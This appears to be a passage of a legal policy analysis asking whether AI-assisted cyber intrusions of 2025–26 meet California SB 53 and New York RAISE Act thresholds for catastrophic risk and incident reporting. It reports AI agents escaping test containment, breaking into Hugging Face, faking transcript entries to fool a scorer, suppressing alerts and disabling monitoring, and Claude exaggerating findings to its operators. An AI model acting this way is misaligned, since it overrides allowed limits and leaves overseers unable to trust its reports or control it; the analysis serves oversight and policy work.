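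The last row covers the software provider's 200 customers. If each had suffered a breach of average cost, the total would have come within $2 million of the threshold or exceeded it. The real figure was probably much lower, because a company whose data leaks from a supplier may have no servers of its own to rebuild. Still, this is the disclosed case where it is easiest to imagine costs adding up to a billion dollars without any single enormous loss.

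### One incident or thirty

Neither act defines "incident", so it is unclear whether the losses from a whole campaign are added together or whether a single break-in must pass the threshold.

GTG-1002 used the same software framework and the same maker's model in all its attacks. But a person entered each target into the framework, and people approved the break-ins along the way, which makes the attacks harder to treat as a single incident. The legislature also seems to have considered and dropped broader wording that would have fitted an espionage campaign well. In July 2025, SB 53 referred to a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", but by September only "single incident" remained. A court would probably infer that a scheme made up of several break-ins is no longer enough.

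The closest precedents come from insurance law, where insurers and their customers often argue over whether a series of losses was one "occurrence". California courts tend to look for a common cause. In *EOTT Energy v. Storebrand* (1996), an appeals court said that hundreds of thefts of diesel fuel could count as one occurrence if they were part of a single organised scheme. New York courts more often ask how close the events were in time and place, and whether one continuous chain of causes links them. In *Appalachian Insurance v. General Electric* (2007), the state's highest court treated thousands of asbestos claims as separate occurrences.

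The courts in those cases were interpreting contracts, not statutes, and a contract may say "occurrence" where a legislature chose "incident". Still, the cases show how judges in the two states could read identical words differently. A California judge who relied on the fuel-theft case would have to explain why the legislature deleted the word "scheme".

For most of the disclosed cases, counting the intrusions as one incident or several wouldn't change the result. Thirty breaches of average cost would total far less than $1 billion, even using the US average. The Hugging Face intrusion was a continuous attack on one company over about three days, so it counts most naturally as one incident, and its effects on other organisations were small. Anthropic's three test incidents happened in different exercises and probably count separately, but the disclosures record no large loss in any of them.

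GTG-50014 may be the exception. Taking 200 customers' data through one software provider looks much more like a single incident than 200 separate break-ins would. The same affiliate also copied login tokens from more than 40 organisations. If both thefts belonged to the same incident, adding 40 victims at the worldwide average cost per breach would raise the total from $998 million to about $1.2 billion. That calculation relies on every generous assumption at once, including that all breach costs are property loss. It doesn't establish that the case reached a billion dollars, but it shows that the meaning of "incident" could matter.

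### Attacks that did cost more than a billion dollars

Several conventional cyberattacks have each caused more than $1 billion in damage. The most expensive was probably NotPetya in June 2017. Russian military hackers hid destructive code in an update to Ukrainian accounting software. The code spread to companies around the world and wiped their computers. Tom Bossert, a former White House homeland security adviser, told *Wired* that the US government had put the damage at more than $10 billion. The drug company Merck alone claimed about $1.4 billion under insurance policies that covered damage to property. NotPetya would be easier to treat as a single incident than most campaigns, because the losses came from one piece of code that spread by itself.

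In February 2024, criminals attacked Change Healthcare, which processes payments and insurance claims for a large part of the American health system. The company took its systems offline, and many doctors and pharmacies couldn't get paid for weeks. Its owner, UnitedHealth Group, put the cost for 2024 at about $3.1 billion. Much of that came from responding to the attack and losing business, so it is less certain that $1 billion of it was property loss.

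In 2017, attackers stole records on about 147 million Americans from the credit-reporting company Equifax, but did nothing else. US prosecutors later charged four members of China's military. Equifax said the breach had cost it about $1.4 billion by early 2019, largely for lawyers, investigations and better security. Data theft alone can therefore cost more than $1 billion, but the breach might still not meet SB 53's property test, because almost all of the money went on costs that may not count.

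| Attack | Estimated cost | Destructive code or encryption | Long outage | Spread through a shared supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, 2017 | More than $10 billion | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Change Healthcare, 2024 | About $3.1 billion | Yes | Yes | Yes; the victim was the supplier |
| Equifax, 2017 | About $1.4 billion | No | No | No |
| GTG-1002, 2025 | None given | None reported | None reported | None reported |
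| GTG-50014, 2025–26 | None given | None reported | None reported | Yes, for theft of data |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | None given | None reported | None reported at Hugging Face | No; the victim was a shared supplier, but the agents' code change never reached its live service |

The AI cases most clearly lacked destruction and long outages. Two of them involved a company that many others depend on, but in both cases the customers could keep working. In one, GTG-50014 used its access to copy data. In the other, Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had tampered with the public models and datasets that its customers download.

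## Can an intrusion that did little damage show a catastrophic risk?

The disclosed AI intrusions probably cost far less than a billion dollars. But both state acts define a risk rather than a loss that has already happened, so an intrusion that did little damage can still be evidence that the same model might do far more damage elsewhere.

Several officials have cited the attack on Hugging Face as evidence of a larger risk. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (2026) reports that a coalition of attorneys general warned that similar conduct could pose serious risks to the public. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, and NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the lawsuit raises possible attacks on power grids, hospitals and banks. The agents did not carry out any such attack at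 Hugging Face, so officials are inferring the larger risk from what the agents did there.

### What makes a risk foreseeable and material

In negligence law, a harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have expected it, whether or not the defendant did. On that approach, a developer can't make a risk unforeseeable by failing to test for it. Courts usually require only that the general kind of harm was foreseeable, not exactly how it would happen.

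The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the state calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Even if a court agrees, that would show only that OpenAI should have expected its agents to break into another company. SB 53 requires a foreseeable risk of a different kind of harm, either mass casualties or enormous property damage.

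Foreseeability also changes over time. In September 2025, a developer could plausibly have said that agents attacking an outside company on their own initiative was only hypothetical, but that claim has been much harder to defend since July 2026.

"Material" is harder to interpret. The closest comparison may be securities law, which uses the word to decide what companies must tell investors, since SB 53 is also largely about disclosure. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the US Supreme Court held that whether a possible event is material depends on both its probability and its size. SB 53 already sets a minimum size, so most of the argument would be about probability. A court might accept a fairly low probability because the harm is so large, but if it accepted any probability at all, the word "material" would have no effect.

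The wording of SB 53 implies that a model can have a dangerous capability without posing a catastrophic risk. In AGORA's copy, the section on frameworks refers to capabilities that "could pose a catastrophic risk". The definition of catastrophic risk is about what a developer's activity "will materially contribute" to, and that depends on who can use the model and what obstacles they face.

### From a small intrusion to a large one

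The argument that a minor intrusion reveals a catastrophic risk goes roughly like this:

1. A model broke into real organisations' networks with little human help.
2. The same model could break into a place where an intrusion can cause mass harm, such as an electricity company.
3. Someone will use it for that, or an agent will do serious damage there by itself.
4. Neither the developer's safeguards nor the target's defences will reliably stop the attack.
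5. So there is a foreseeable and material risk of mass harm.

GTG-1002 is only weak evidence that the same model could succeed against a more dangerous target. Claude reported credentials that did not work and presented public information as discoveries, and most of the attacks on roughly 30 organisations failed. A spy can tolerate such failures by trying many companies, but someone who wants to black out a particular city has to succeed against one well-defended company, and a few invented findings could ruin the attempt. Utilities and chemical plants also often separate their control systems from their office networks, so stealing a company's files doesn't show that a model could damage its equipment.

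Laboratory tests had similar limits in early 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes testing the model on hacking puzzles, known weaknesses in web applications and simulated networks. The model passed OpenAI's thresholds on all three. But OpenAI warned that such results may not show that a model can carry out large-scale attacks on hardened targets, partly because the simulated networks had no defenders to notice the model and interfere.

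The objection about capability has weakened since then. At Hugging Face, the agents went from one foothold to administrator-level access in less than 13 hours. *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, the agents also discovered a previously unknown vulnerability. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra its highest cyber rating, "critical". But the abilities of newer models are not evidence of what the older Claude model used by GTG-1002 could have done.

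GTG-1002's intrusions may not show that somebody will use the model for mass harm, because the group wanted information, and a government spying on a chemical manufacturer may not want to blow it up. Other attackers do want destruction, as those behind NotPetya did. But the large attack must itself meet the conduct element, and Anthropic found that people kept the decisions that mattered most to them. A saboteur would probably insist on approving the step that cuts off the power, and that approval could take the attack outside the oversight item.

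The conduct of agents acting on their own fits the definition better, but the agents at Hugging Face were trying to understand a test scorer and apparently weren't trying to damage anything. Mass harm would have to be a side effect. Agents can do harm by accident, as they did in early July when they overloaded one of OpenAI's internal services and took it down. A similar accident on a hospital network could be dangerous, though it would take much more than a brief outage to kill or seriously injure over 50 people.

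The dispute over barriers is mostly about safeguards. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes how the company trained GPT-5.3-Codex to refuse clearly malicious requests and used automated monitors to send high-risk traffic to a less capable model. Developers can also limit who has access to a model. According to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House had asked Anthropic not to expand access to Mythos, seemingly in part because of the model's cyber capabilities.

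These measures make it harder for strangers to misuse a model, but GTG-1002's operators got Claude's help by pretending to be defenders. Limits on customers also don't protect against a developer's own tests. In a multistate letter, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) wrote that OpenAI had failed to confirm that its supposedly isolated test environment was isolated. According to California's complaint, as quoted by the Associated Press, OpenAI reported in October that agents it was using internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

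NPR also reports California's claim that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No known case ended in catastrophe, but a record of that length provides little reassurance. If there had been 80 independent incidents, each with the same chance of catastrophe, seeing no catastrophes would still be compatible with a chance of up to about 3.7 percent per incident, at 95 percent confidence. The real incidents were neither independent nor alike, so this figure isn't an estimate of the actual danger.

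Some invented numbers help to show which evidence matters most. Suppose a developer estimates the following probabilities for the coming year, each assuming the ones before it:

- 50 percent that the model is capable of a sufficiently damaging attack;
- 5 percent that a person or an agent starts one;
- 10 percent that the barriers fail;
- 20 percent that the attack then meets both the harm and conduct elements.

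Multiplied together, these give a combined probability of 0.05 percent, or 1 in 2,000. If an intrusion proves that the model is capable, the combined probability doubles to 1 in 1,000. If it shows that the barriers fail half the time, the probability rises fivefold, to 1 in 400. Proof of capability therefore raises the estimate less than people might expect when a developer already thought the capability likely.

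It is unclear whether a risk of 1 in 2,000 is "material". Britain's Health and Safety Executive proposed in 2001 that the risk of an industrial accident killing 50 or more people should be regarded as intolerable above 1 in 5,000 a year. That guidance doesn't bind a California court, but it suggests that a risk well under 1 percent a year can still be serious.

SB 53 also leaves unclear whether developers should assess risk before or after applying safeguards. Its section on frameworks mentions assessing a model's capabilities first and applying mitigations afterwards, which suggests assessing the model without safeguards. But the definition of catastrophic risk concerns what a developer's activity will contribute to, and that activity includes the safeguards actually in place. Assessing the model with its safeguards seems better for deciding whether a catastrophic risk exists, as long as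 the developer doesn't count safeguards it has switched off.

GTG-1002 alone therefore probably doesn't establish a catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face intrusion is much better evidence, because capable agents defeated their developer's containment. But it doesn't establish how likely such agents are to cause mass harm, and a court would need other evidence for that.

### Material contribution

SB 53 doesn't specify how large a material contribution must be. One guide is California's standard jury instruction on causation, which requires a "substantial factor" that is more than remote or trivial.

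If Anthropic is right that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work in GTG-1002's intrusions, Claude easily meets that test. Anthropic's deployment of Claude also contributed, since the operators could not have used the model otherwise.

A better defence is that a state-sponsored group could have done the same thing without AI. The jury instruction partly supports this, because conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened anyway. The techniques were ordinary, and a government can hire hackers. But Logan Graham's comparison with a ten-person team suggests that the group would have needed many more people, and it might have attacked fewer companies or worked more slowly. Nobody has shown that it would have run the same campaign by hand.

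For an intrusion to count as catastrophic, the model would have to contribute materially to the deaths, injuries or property damage, not just to the break-in. The break-in and the harm are often hard to separate. If Claude got attackers into a power company's control room and they shut down the grid themselves, Claude would still have contributed materially to the blackout. Giving them only the company's telephone number would not be a material contribution.

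### Three exclusions tested on GTG-1002

The exclusion for publicly available information might seem to cover much of GTG-1002's activity. A language model's direct output is text, including the commands that other software runs, so a developer could argue that Claude only provided "information". Many of the hacking methods were also public.

The argument fails, though, because the victims' credentials and the layout of their internal networks were not public. Even when a command came from a textbook, the danger came from running it inside a victim's network.

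GTG-1002 also used widely available hacking tools, but the exclusion for harm caused "in combination with other software" fits this case poorly because Claude contributed materially. It ran the tools, interpreted their results and decided much of what to do next. The exclusion would better fit an attack in which conventional malware destroyed the data and a model only proofread the ransom note.

In the exclusion for lawful federal activity, "the federal government" means the US government, so a Chinese operation doesn't qualify even if Chinese law permits it. If an American intelligence agency lawfully used the same model in the same way against foreign companies, the exclusion would cover the risk, however much harm the victims suffered.

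### Duties that do not require a catastrophe

SB 53's main duties apply without any incident, or even proof of a catastrophic risk. A large frontier developer's published framework must describe its approach to ten subjects. Those most relevant to an intrusion include:

- setting thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and assessing models against them;
- applying mitigations based on the results;
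- reviewing both before deploying a model or using it extensively inside the company;
- managing risks from internal use, including a model getting round oversight.

The developer must also comply with the framework, so it can violate SB 53 by leaving out a safeguard it promised, even if the model never harms anyone. It can change the framework, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

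In the transparency report for each new model, a large developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, the involvement of outside evaluators and the other steps it took under its framework. It must do this even if it concludes that the risk is negligible.

The research model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion was never meant for release, so the summaries of risk from internal use are more relevant than a transparency report. Large developers must send these summaries to Cal OES every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they set and report in writing. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* directs developers to a confidential portal. SB 53 exempts the summaries from public-records requests, so outsiders can't find out whether OpenAI's summaries mentioned its agents' earlier escapes.

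OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, may also cover less internal use than SB 53 does. The framework applies to models the company has deployed externally. For risks from getting around oversight, it also applies to models deployed "in some cases internally". SB 53 covers catastrophic risk from internal use in general and gives getting around oversight only as an example.

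The ban on materially false or misleading statements also covers statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that had seen its agents break out repeatedly could therefore violate the ban by assuring the public that it had the risk under control.

California makes a similar accusation in its lawsuit, calling OpenAI's safety promises deceptive. But press accounts describe claims of public nuisance and unfair competition, and NPR, the Los Angeles Times and the Associated Press do not mention SB 53. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the state is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation, far below SB 53's maximum of $1 million. The older laws probably appeal to the state partly because it doesn't have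 to prove a risk of 50 casualties or a billion dollars in damage.

### How OpenAI sets its cyber thresholds

SB 53 leaves developers to choose their own thresholds. OpenAI's framework divides cyber capability into three tiers. The top two closely match the top two levels of the company's older, voluntary Preparedness Framework.

| Tier | What the model can do | Closest Preparedness level |
|---|---|---|
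| 1 | Help no more than public resources do, or give material technical help with known methods of attack | Below High |
| 2 | Automate whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities | High |
| 3 | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal | Critical |

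The tiers measure what a model can do and don't specify a number of casualties or a sum of money. That is sensible, since nobody can test whether a model would injure more than 50 people. OpenAI separately judges the "residual" risk that remains after safeguards. If the safeguards are good enough, a model can reach Tier 3 without posing a catastrophic risk in the legal sense.

OpenAI restates the legal definition imprecisely, as "greater than 50 fatalities". SB 53 counts deaths and serious injuries together, so an attack that seriously injured 60 people and killed nobody would meet the law's figure but not OpenAI's. However, OpenAI says its definition "includes" such risks, so it could cover others too. Its cyber category is broader than the law because it covers help for malicious people and has no condition about human oversight. A campaign like GTG-1002 would therefore be relevant however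 closely its operators supervised it.

The 2025 Preparedness Framework sets a much higher threshold for severe harm, which it defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A Critical rating is therefore not a finding under SB 53, but it is strong evidence of capability. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra that rating in September 2026, which makes it hard to argue that the model could attack only weakly defended targets.

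### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI's thresholds caused a legal dispute within weeks of SB 53 taking effect. On 5 February 2026, the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level, but took the precaution because it couldn't rule out the possibility.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the release broke SB 53 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI's framework required special safeguards for models at this level, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

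OpenAI replied that it needed the extra safeguards only if high cyber capability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. The company admitted the wording of its framework was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the model's safety report. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, answered that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him.

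OpenAI was less cautious about autonomy than about cybersecurity, which weakens its reply even if its reading of the framework is right. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that level out. On autonomy, it relied on the model not having demonstrated the ability, although it acknowledged having no definitive test for it. If it had been as cautious about autonomy, it would have needed the extra safeguards. But SB 53 holds a developer to its published framework, so this inconsistency breaks the law only if it violated the framework.

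The timing of the clarification also matters, because a company that could reinterpret its framework in the same document that announces a model would have little reason to follow the framework. But if the original wording was ambiguous, explaining it need not change what it meant. A court would have to read the framework as it stood before 5 February.

No court seems to have done so. In February the attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny any investigation, and it doesn't appear to have announced a finding or a penalty over GPT-5.3-Codex since. The office said in the autumn that it was monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California law, but that announcement, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Department of Justice, 2026), concerned OpenAI's cybersecurity incidents.

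The Midas Project made a new complaint in September. Forlini reported that it accused OpenAI of not publishing risk tiers for GPT-6 Astra or two GPT-5.6 releases, although the company's new framework describes tiers for cyber offence, loss of control and two other risks. OpenAI again said it was confident it had complied, and pointed to its assessments under the Preparedness Framework.

That answer is fairly good for cyber offence, because a Critical rating conveys much the same information as Tier 3. It is weaker for loss of control, which the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework doesn't assess. OpenAI's best defence may be that it promised in its framework to use tiers only "where appropriate and practicable" and described most of the loss-of-control tiers as exploratory. But SB 53 separately requires the company to summarize any assessments of catastrophic risk it made under that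 framework.

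## Did California or New York law require a report?

A large developer has to publish a framework and regularly send the state a summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, even if nothing goes wrong. An incident report is due only after a critical safety incident. California's reporting duty began on 1 January 2026, too late to cover GTG-1002, and New York's doesn't begin until 1 January 2027. The main case to consider is therefore the Hugging Face intrusion, which OpenAI probably didn't have to report to Cal OES. The argument that it did is stronger than official statements suggest, but it depends almost entirely on one category of incident that several summaries of the law leave out.

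### The four categories

SB 53 and the RAISE Act list the same four categories of critical safety incident. Illinois uses them too, as Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, an analysis for the Institute for Law & AI. The categories are:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or copying or changing them, that results in death or bodily injury (weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model);
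- "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk";
- death or bodily injury caused by losing control of a frontier model;
- a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

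Only the deception category can apply before anyone has suffered harm. A model could meet it without ever leaving its developer's own computers.

The categories for weights and loss of control require a physical injury, but one is enough, and it doesn't have to be serious. A broken wrist would qualify. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan described a higher threshold at a hearing on 10 August 2026. According to CalMatters' transcript, she said that a loss of control had to be capable of killing or seriously injuring 50 people or causing a billion dollars in damage. Property damage doesn't count in either category. If agents escaped their developer's control and destroyed $900 million of equipment without hurting anyone, neither category would apply.

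None of the disclosed intrusions is known to have injured anyone, so neither category applies. The reporting duty therefore doesn't depend on whether OpenAI lost control of its agents at Hugging Face.

The list also leaves a large gap for attacks that people direct. Suppose a criminal uses a rented model to shut down a hospital's computers, approves every step, and three patients die. Nobody has stolen the weights, and the model has done what its user asked without deceiving its developer. The criminal's supervision probably also takes the attack outside the definition of catastrophic risk. If so, the developer would have no duty to tell Cal OES about the deaths, even if it knew how its model had contributed.

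Short descriptions of the law often omit the deception category. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), the background paper for the August hearing, says developers must report incidents that result in death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage. Under that description, the Hugging Face intrusion wouldn't have to be reported.

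### How much harm is enough?

"Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" could mean harm that reaches the full threshold, or any harm from the danger the law describes.

The argument for requiring the full threshold is that a risk materialises when the feared event happens. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 casualties or more than $1 billion in property damage, so on this reading smaller harm would not count. Arnold and Llerena read the category this way. The wording of the neighbouring categories supports their reading, because legislators wrote "death or bodily injury" where they wanted a lower threshold.

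One argument for a lower bar is that the word "harm" has no number attached. If a dam that could drown a whole town bursts and drowns three people, most of us would say that the risk from the dam had materialised. A lower bar would also make the category more useful as a warning. The AI Safety Newsletter describes incident reports as a way for governments to intervene before incidents "escalate into catastrophic outcomes", and it is too late for that once 50 people are dead. SB 53's instruction to construe the act liberally also supports a lower bar.

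The full threshold is still the more natural reading. In the dam example, people are thinking of the risk that the dam will burst, whereas SB 53 defines the risk by how much harm results. A report after a catastrophe could also be useful. If a blackout killed 60 people, perhaps only the developer would know that its model had caused it.

If the full threshold applies, the Hugging Face intrusion fell far short of it. If any harm is enough, the case is arguable, because the company had to rebuild servers and the agents' conduct fits the definition. But that reading would still require that OpenAI's agents already posed a catastrophic risk and that the break-in was that risk coming true. Much of what the agents did was copy code and credentials, which is a different kind of harm from mass casualties.

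### Did the agents deceive OpenAI?

The remaining category is deception. In July 2026, when nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide anything, Arnold and Llerena wrote that the agents might have deceived OpenAI or might simply have used every available means to solve the task.

The outside investigators' August report strengthened the case for deception by describing the false entries in OpenAI's transcripts. Arnold and Llerena had warned that deception is hard to define if it depends on an AI agent's intentions. Here the evidence of intention is unusually good, because the agents wrote out their reasons before tampering.

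The escape itself probably wasn't deception, because the agents got out by exploiting weaknesses in OpenAI's systems, not by misleading the company. The agents did deceive Hugging Face. They used other people's credentials to get into its systems, and one of them disguised a malicious code change there as a temporary diagnostic. Neither act counts, because the law requires deception "against the frontier developer", which here is OpenAI.

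The false transcript entries are a better fit. Their apparent purpose was to fool OpenAI's automated scorer, not a person, but that should still count as deceiving OpenAI, just as a passenger who gets through an automatic barrier with a forged ticket has deceived the railway. Software does much of the monitoring of AI agents because they produce far more text than people can read, so the word "monitoring" would cover very little if only lies told to people counted.

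It is less clear that the scorer was a control or a form of monitoring. A scorer mainly measures performance, but the agents expected this one to check whether they had obeyed the rule about which weakness to exploit, and that kind of check is a form of monitoring. The agents were trying to get past a check that OpenAI's version didn't make. That may not matter, since "to subvert" describes a purpose and doesn't seem to require success.

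The agents therefore probably used deceptive techniques against OpenAI. But the evidence is weak, because the false entries the investigators found were only small trials of the technique.

### Does the exclusion for evaluations apply?

OpenAI was testing its models at the time. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that California's law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Mission Local (2026) described reportable incidents as those that happen "outside of an evaluation".

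Both descriptions omit that the exclusion covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". "This behavior" most naturally means deceiving the developer to subvert its controls. OpenAI, however, designed its test to measure whether models could break into practice targets. Arnold and Llerena also think this part of the definition is arguably met.

KQED reports another case that fits the exclusion better. In April, a researcher testing Anthropic's Mythos before its release dared the model to escape from a sealed-off system and get in touch once it was out. Mythos did so, and also found its own way onto the wider internet. The test was plainly designed to elicit the escape, since the researcher had asked for it. It arguably wasn't designed to elicit the move onto the wider internet, so the exclusion may cover only part of an incident.

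OpenAI could reply that a hacking test is supposed to elicit attempts to get round security, and that it had switched off its usual filters to see how far the models could go. But it wanted them to defeat the practice targets' security, not its own. Exempting every evaluation would also leave developers with little to report from the period before release, when dangerous behaviour may well first appear. The Hugging Face intrusion meets this requirement more clearly than any other in the deception category.

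### Did the deception show a greater catastrophic risk?

Arnold and Llerena think this is the hardest requirement to satisfy. One of their two reasons is that better hacking ability makes the possible consequences of an agent's actions more serious, but so do most improvements in AI. This is a good point, because if more serious possible consequences were enough, almost every new model would demonstrate increased risk.

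Their other reason is that the intrusion was far from a catastrophe, since it caused limited financial harm and no physical injury. This reason is weaker because the deception category doesn't require any harm, and a near-disaster that causes no harm can still reveal a serious danger.

The law requires an increase in risk but doesn't specify the baseline, which could be an earlier model, the same model without the deception, or what the developer believed before the incident. The last makes the most sense for a reporting law, because an incident would then count if it should change anyone's view of the risk. By that standard, the Hugging Face intrusion looks important. Hundreds of agents defeated their developer's containment and attacked an outside company, and the developer didn't learn of it until a week after the attack ended.

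However, the deception itself has to demonstrate the increased risk, because the law refers to a model that uses deceptive techniques "in a manner that" demonstrates it. The most alarming facts about the Hugging Face incident are the escape, the coordination between agents and the speed of the break-in. The deception of OpenAI was a minor part of the incident, and the transcripts still showed what the agents were doing.

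OpenAI probably had no duty to report. The legal wording better supports looking only at the false entries, and a court that did so probably wouldn't find a materially increased catastrophic risk, although agents that can falsify their developer's records could become much harder to stop. A court that looked at the whole episode might well find such a risk, so a cautious lawyer might have told the company to file a report anyway.

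### What the officials and OpenAI said

At the August hearing, Bauer-Kahan asked Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of Cal OES, whether his office had received any reports through its online portal. Snow said the office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on the incidents but that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold".

CalMatters' transcript leaves some doubt about which threshold Snow meant. He said he was repeating something Bauer-Kahan had mentioned earlier. She had said that no company met the law's thresholds when it passed, which sounds like a remark about the size of models or companies. But after his answer, she listed several thresholds together, including company finances, 50 casualties and a billion dollars in damage.

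Snow most likely meant that the incident didn't qualify. Earlier in his testimony, he said the public knew about these incidents through "voluntary public disclosure, not a reporting obligation under existing legislation". OpenAI's revenue is also far above $500 million.

Neither of them mentioned deception in that exchange, and Snow didn't say which part of the definition the intrusion didn't meet. He spoke 16 days before the outside investigators published their evidence of false transcript entries. California's Supreme Court held in *Yamaha v. State Board of Equalization* (1998) that the weight of an agency's interpretation depends on the circumstances, including how carefully the agency considered it. A brief answer at a hearing would probably carry little weight, especially since the attorney general, not Cal OES, enforces SB 53.

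A Cal OES spokesperson later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, but it doesn't explain why this incident wasn't reportable. Snow also told the hearing that since the incidents his office had briefed developers on their reporting obligations and scheduled more meetings, so Cal OES may have thought the companies needed those obligations explained.

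OpenAI did not answer the question at the hearing. John Lindsay, who works on security there, said he couldn't give "a categorical legal or policy classification" until the company had finished its investigation, and offered to follow up with the committee. He also said that loss of control has technical and legal meanings, and that OpenAI considers whether humans could contain a model's actions.

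Later that month, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to dangerous conduct during training and testing. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* cites a Politico report that the Hugging Face incident fell outside the existing disclosure rules. The request suggests that OpenAI didn't think the law clearly covered such events, though a company can also support an amendment to remove doubt.

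California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, doesn't appear to have said whether OpenAI owed the state a report, although his office has sued the company.

### The other intrusions

Anthropic's three test incidents probably didn't require a report either. Anthropic found them by reading its own transcripts and doesn't describe the models trying to mislead it. Kyla Guru of Anthropic told the August hearing that the instructions had said Claude had no internet access, and that the real organisations had names very similar to the examples in the test. Both make a genuine mistake more plausible.

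She also said that one of the models involved was not a frontier model. If she meant that it fell below the legal compute threshold, SB 53 imposed no duty to report that incident.

Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions while the UK AI Security Institute was testing it. Even if the model had misled the institute, that alone wouldn't meet the deception category, because the institute isn't the model's developer. The public accounts of the Medicare portal case and the Meta and Google cases don't describe deception of the developer or any injury. Mission Local mentions another case, first reported by Reuters, in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website in May, but gives too little detail to judge whether either law required a report.

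California's lawsuit cites an October disclosure that OpenAI's internal agents could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. This might fit the deception category better. If agents did this during ordinary work, the exclusion for evaluations wouldn't apply. But the disclosure describes an ability that agents may not have used, and disabling a monitor openly may not be deception.

GTG-1002 doesn't fit the deception category because the law covers only a model that deceives its developer, and in this case the operators lied to Claude about who they were. Claude also gave the operators false information when it exaggerated its findings, but they were its users, not its developer. Even if SB 53 had been in force, Anthropic would have had no duty to report the campaign unless the losses were far larger than anyone has suggested. The same is true of the human-directed campaigns that Anthropic found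 in 2026, when the law was in force.

### How long developers have to report

California gives a developer 15 days to report from "discovering the critical safety incident", according to section 22757.13 on Counsel Stack, a legal research site. It isn't clear whether the 15 days start when the developer discovers the event or only once it also discovers that the event qualifies as a critical safety incident. In the second case, a company could delay the deadline by putting off its legal analysis. A court would probably resist that, but it might accept that a company hasn't discovered deception until it finds evidence of it.

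The difference could have mattered in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion on 20 July, and a 15-day deadline counted from then would have fallen on 4 August, six days before the hearing. But the evidence of false transcript entries became public only on 26 August. If OpenAI first learned about the entries that day, the deadline would have been 10 September.

New York's law is clearer about when its 72 hours start. As DWT explains, facts that support a reasonable belief are enough to start them, so a developer can't postpone the deadline by refusing to reach a conclusion.

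The table shows what the deadlines would have been if each case had been a critical safety incident and both laws had been in force. Each deadline runs from the date the developer found the intrusion.

| Case | Developer found it | New York deadline (72 hours) | California deadline (15 days) | Developer told the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Mid-September 2025 | About 18 September | About 30 September | 13 November |
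| Hugging Face | 20 July 2026 | 23 July | 4 August | 21 July |
| Anthropic's three test incidents | 24 July 2026 | 27 July | 8 August | 30 July |

OpenAI first disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion before either state's deadline, so the deadlines alone wouldn't have made it do so any sooner. Anthropic's statement about its tests would have met California's deadline but missed New York's by three days. A blog post isn't an official report, so neither company would have complied just by publishing one.

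Nobody noticed the earliest of Anthropic's test incidents for about three months, so no reporting deadline would have helped. The evidence was in Anthropic's logs the whole time, but a company probably hasn't discovered an incident, or learned the facts about it, until somebody reads the logs.

In both states, a developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, about a critical safety incident that poses "an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury". But a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only after someone has been injured. If an out-of-control agent in a hospital's network were about to switch off life-support equipment, the 24-hour duty wouldn't begin until someone was injured, unless the agent had also deceived its developer in the way the law describes. Other laws might still require a warning.

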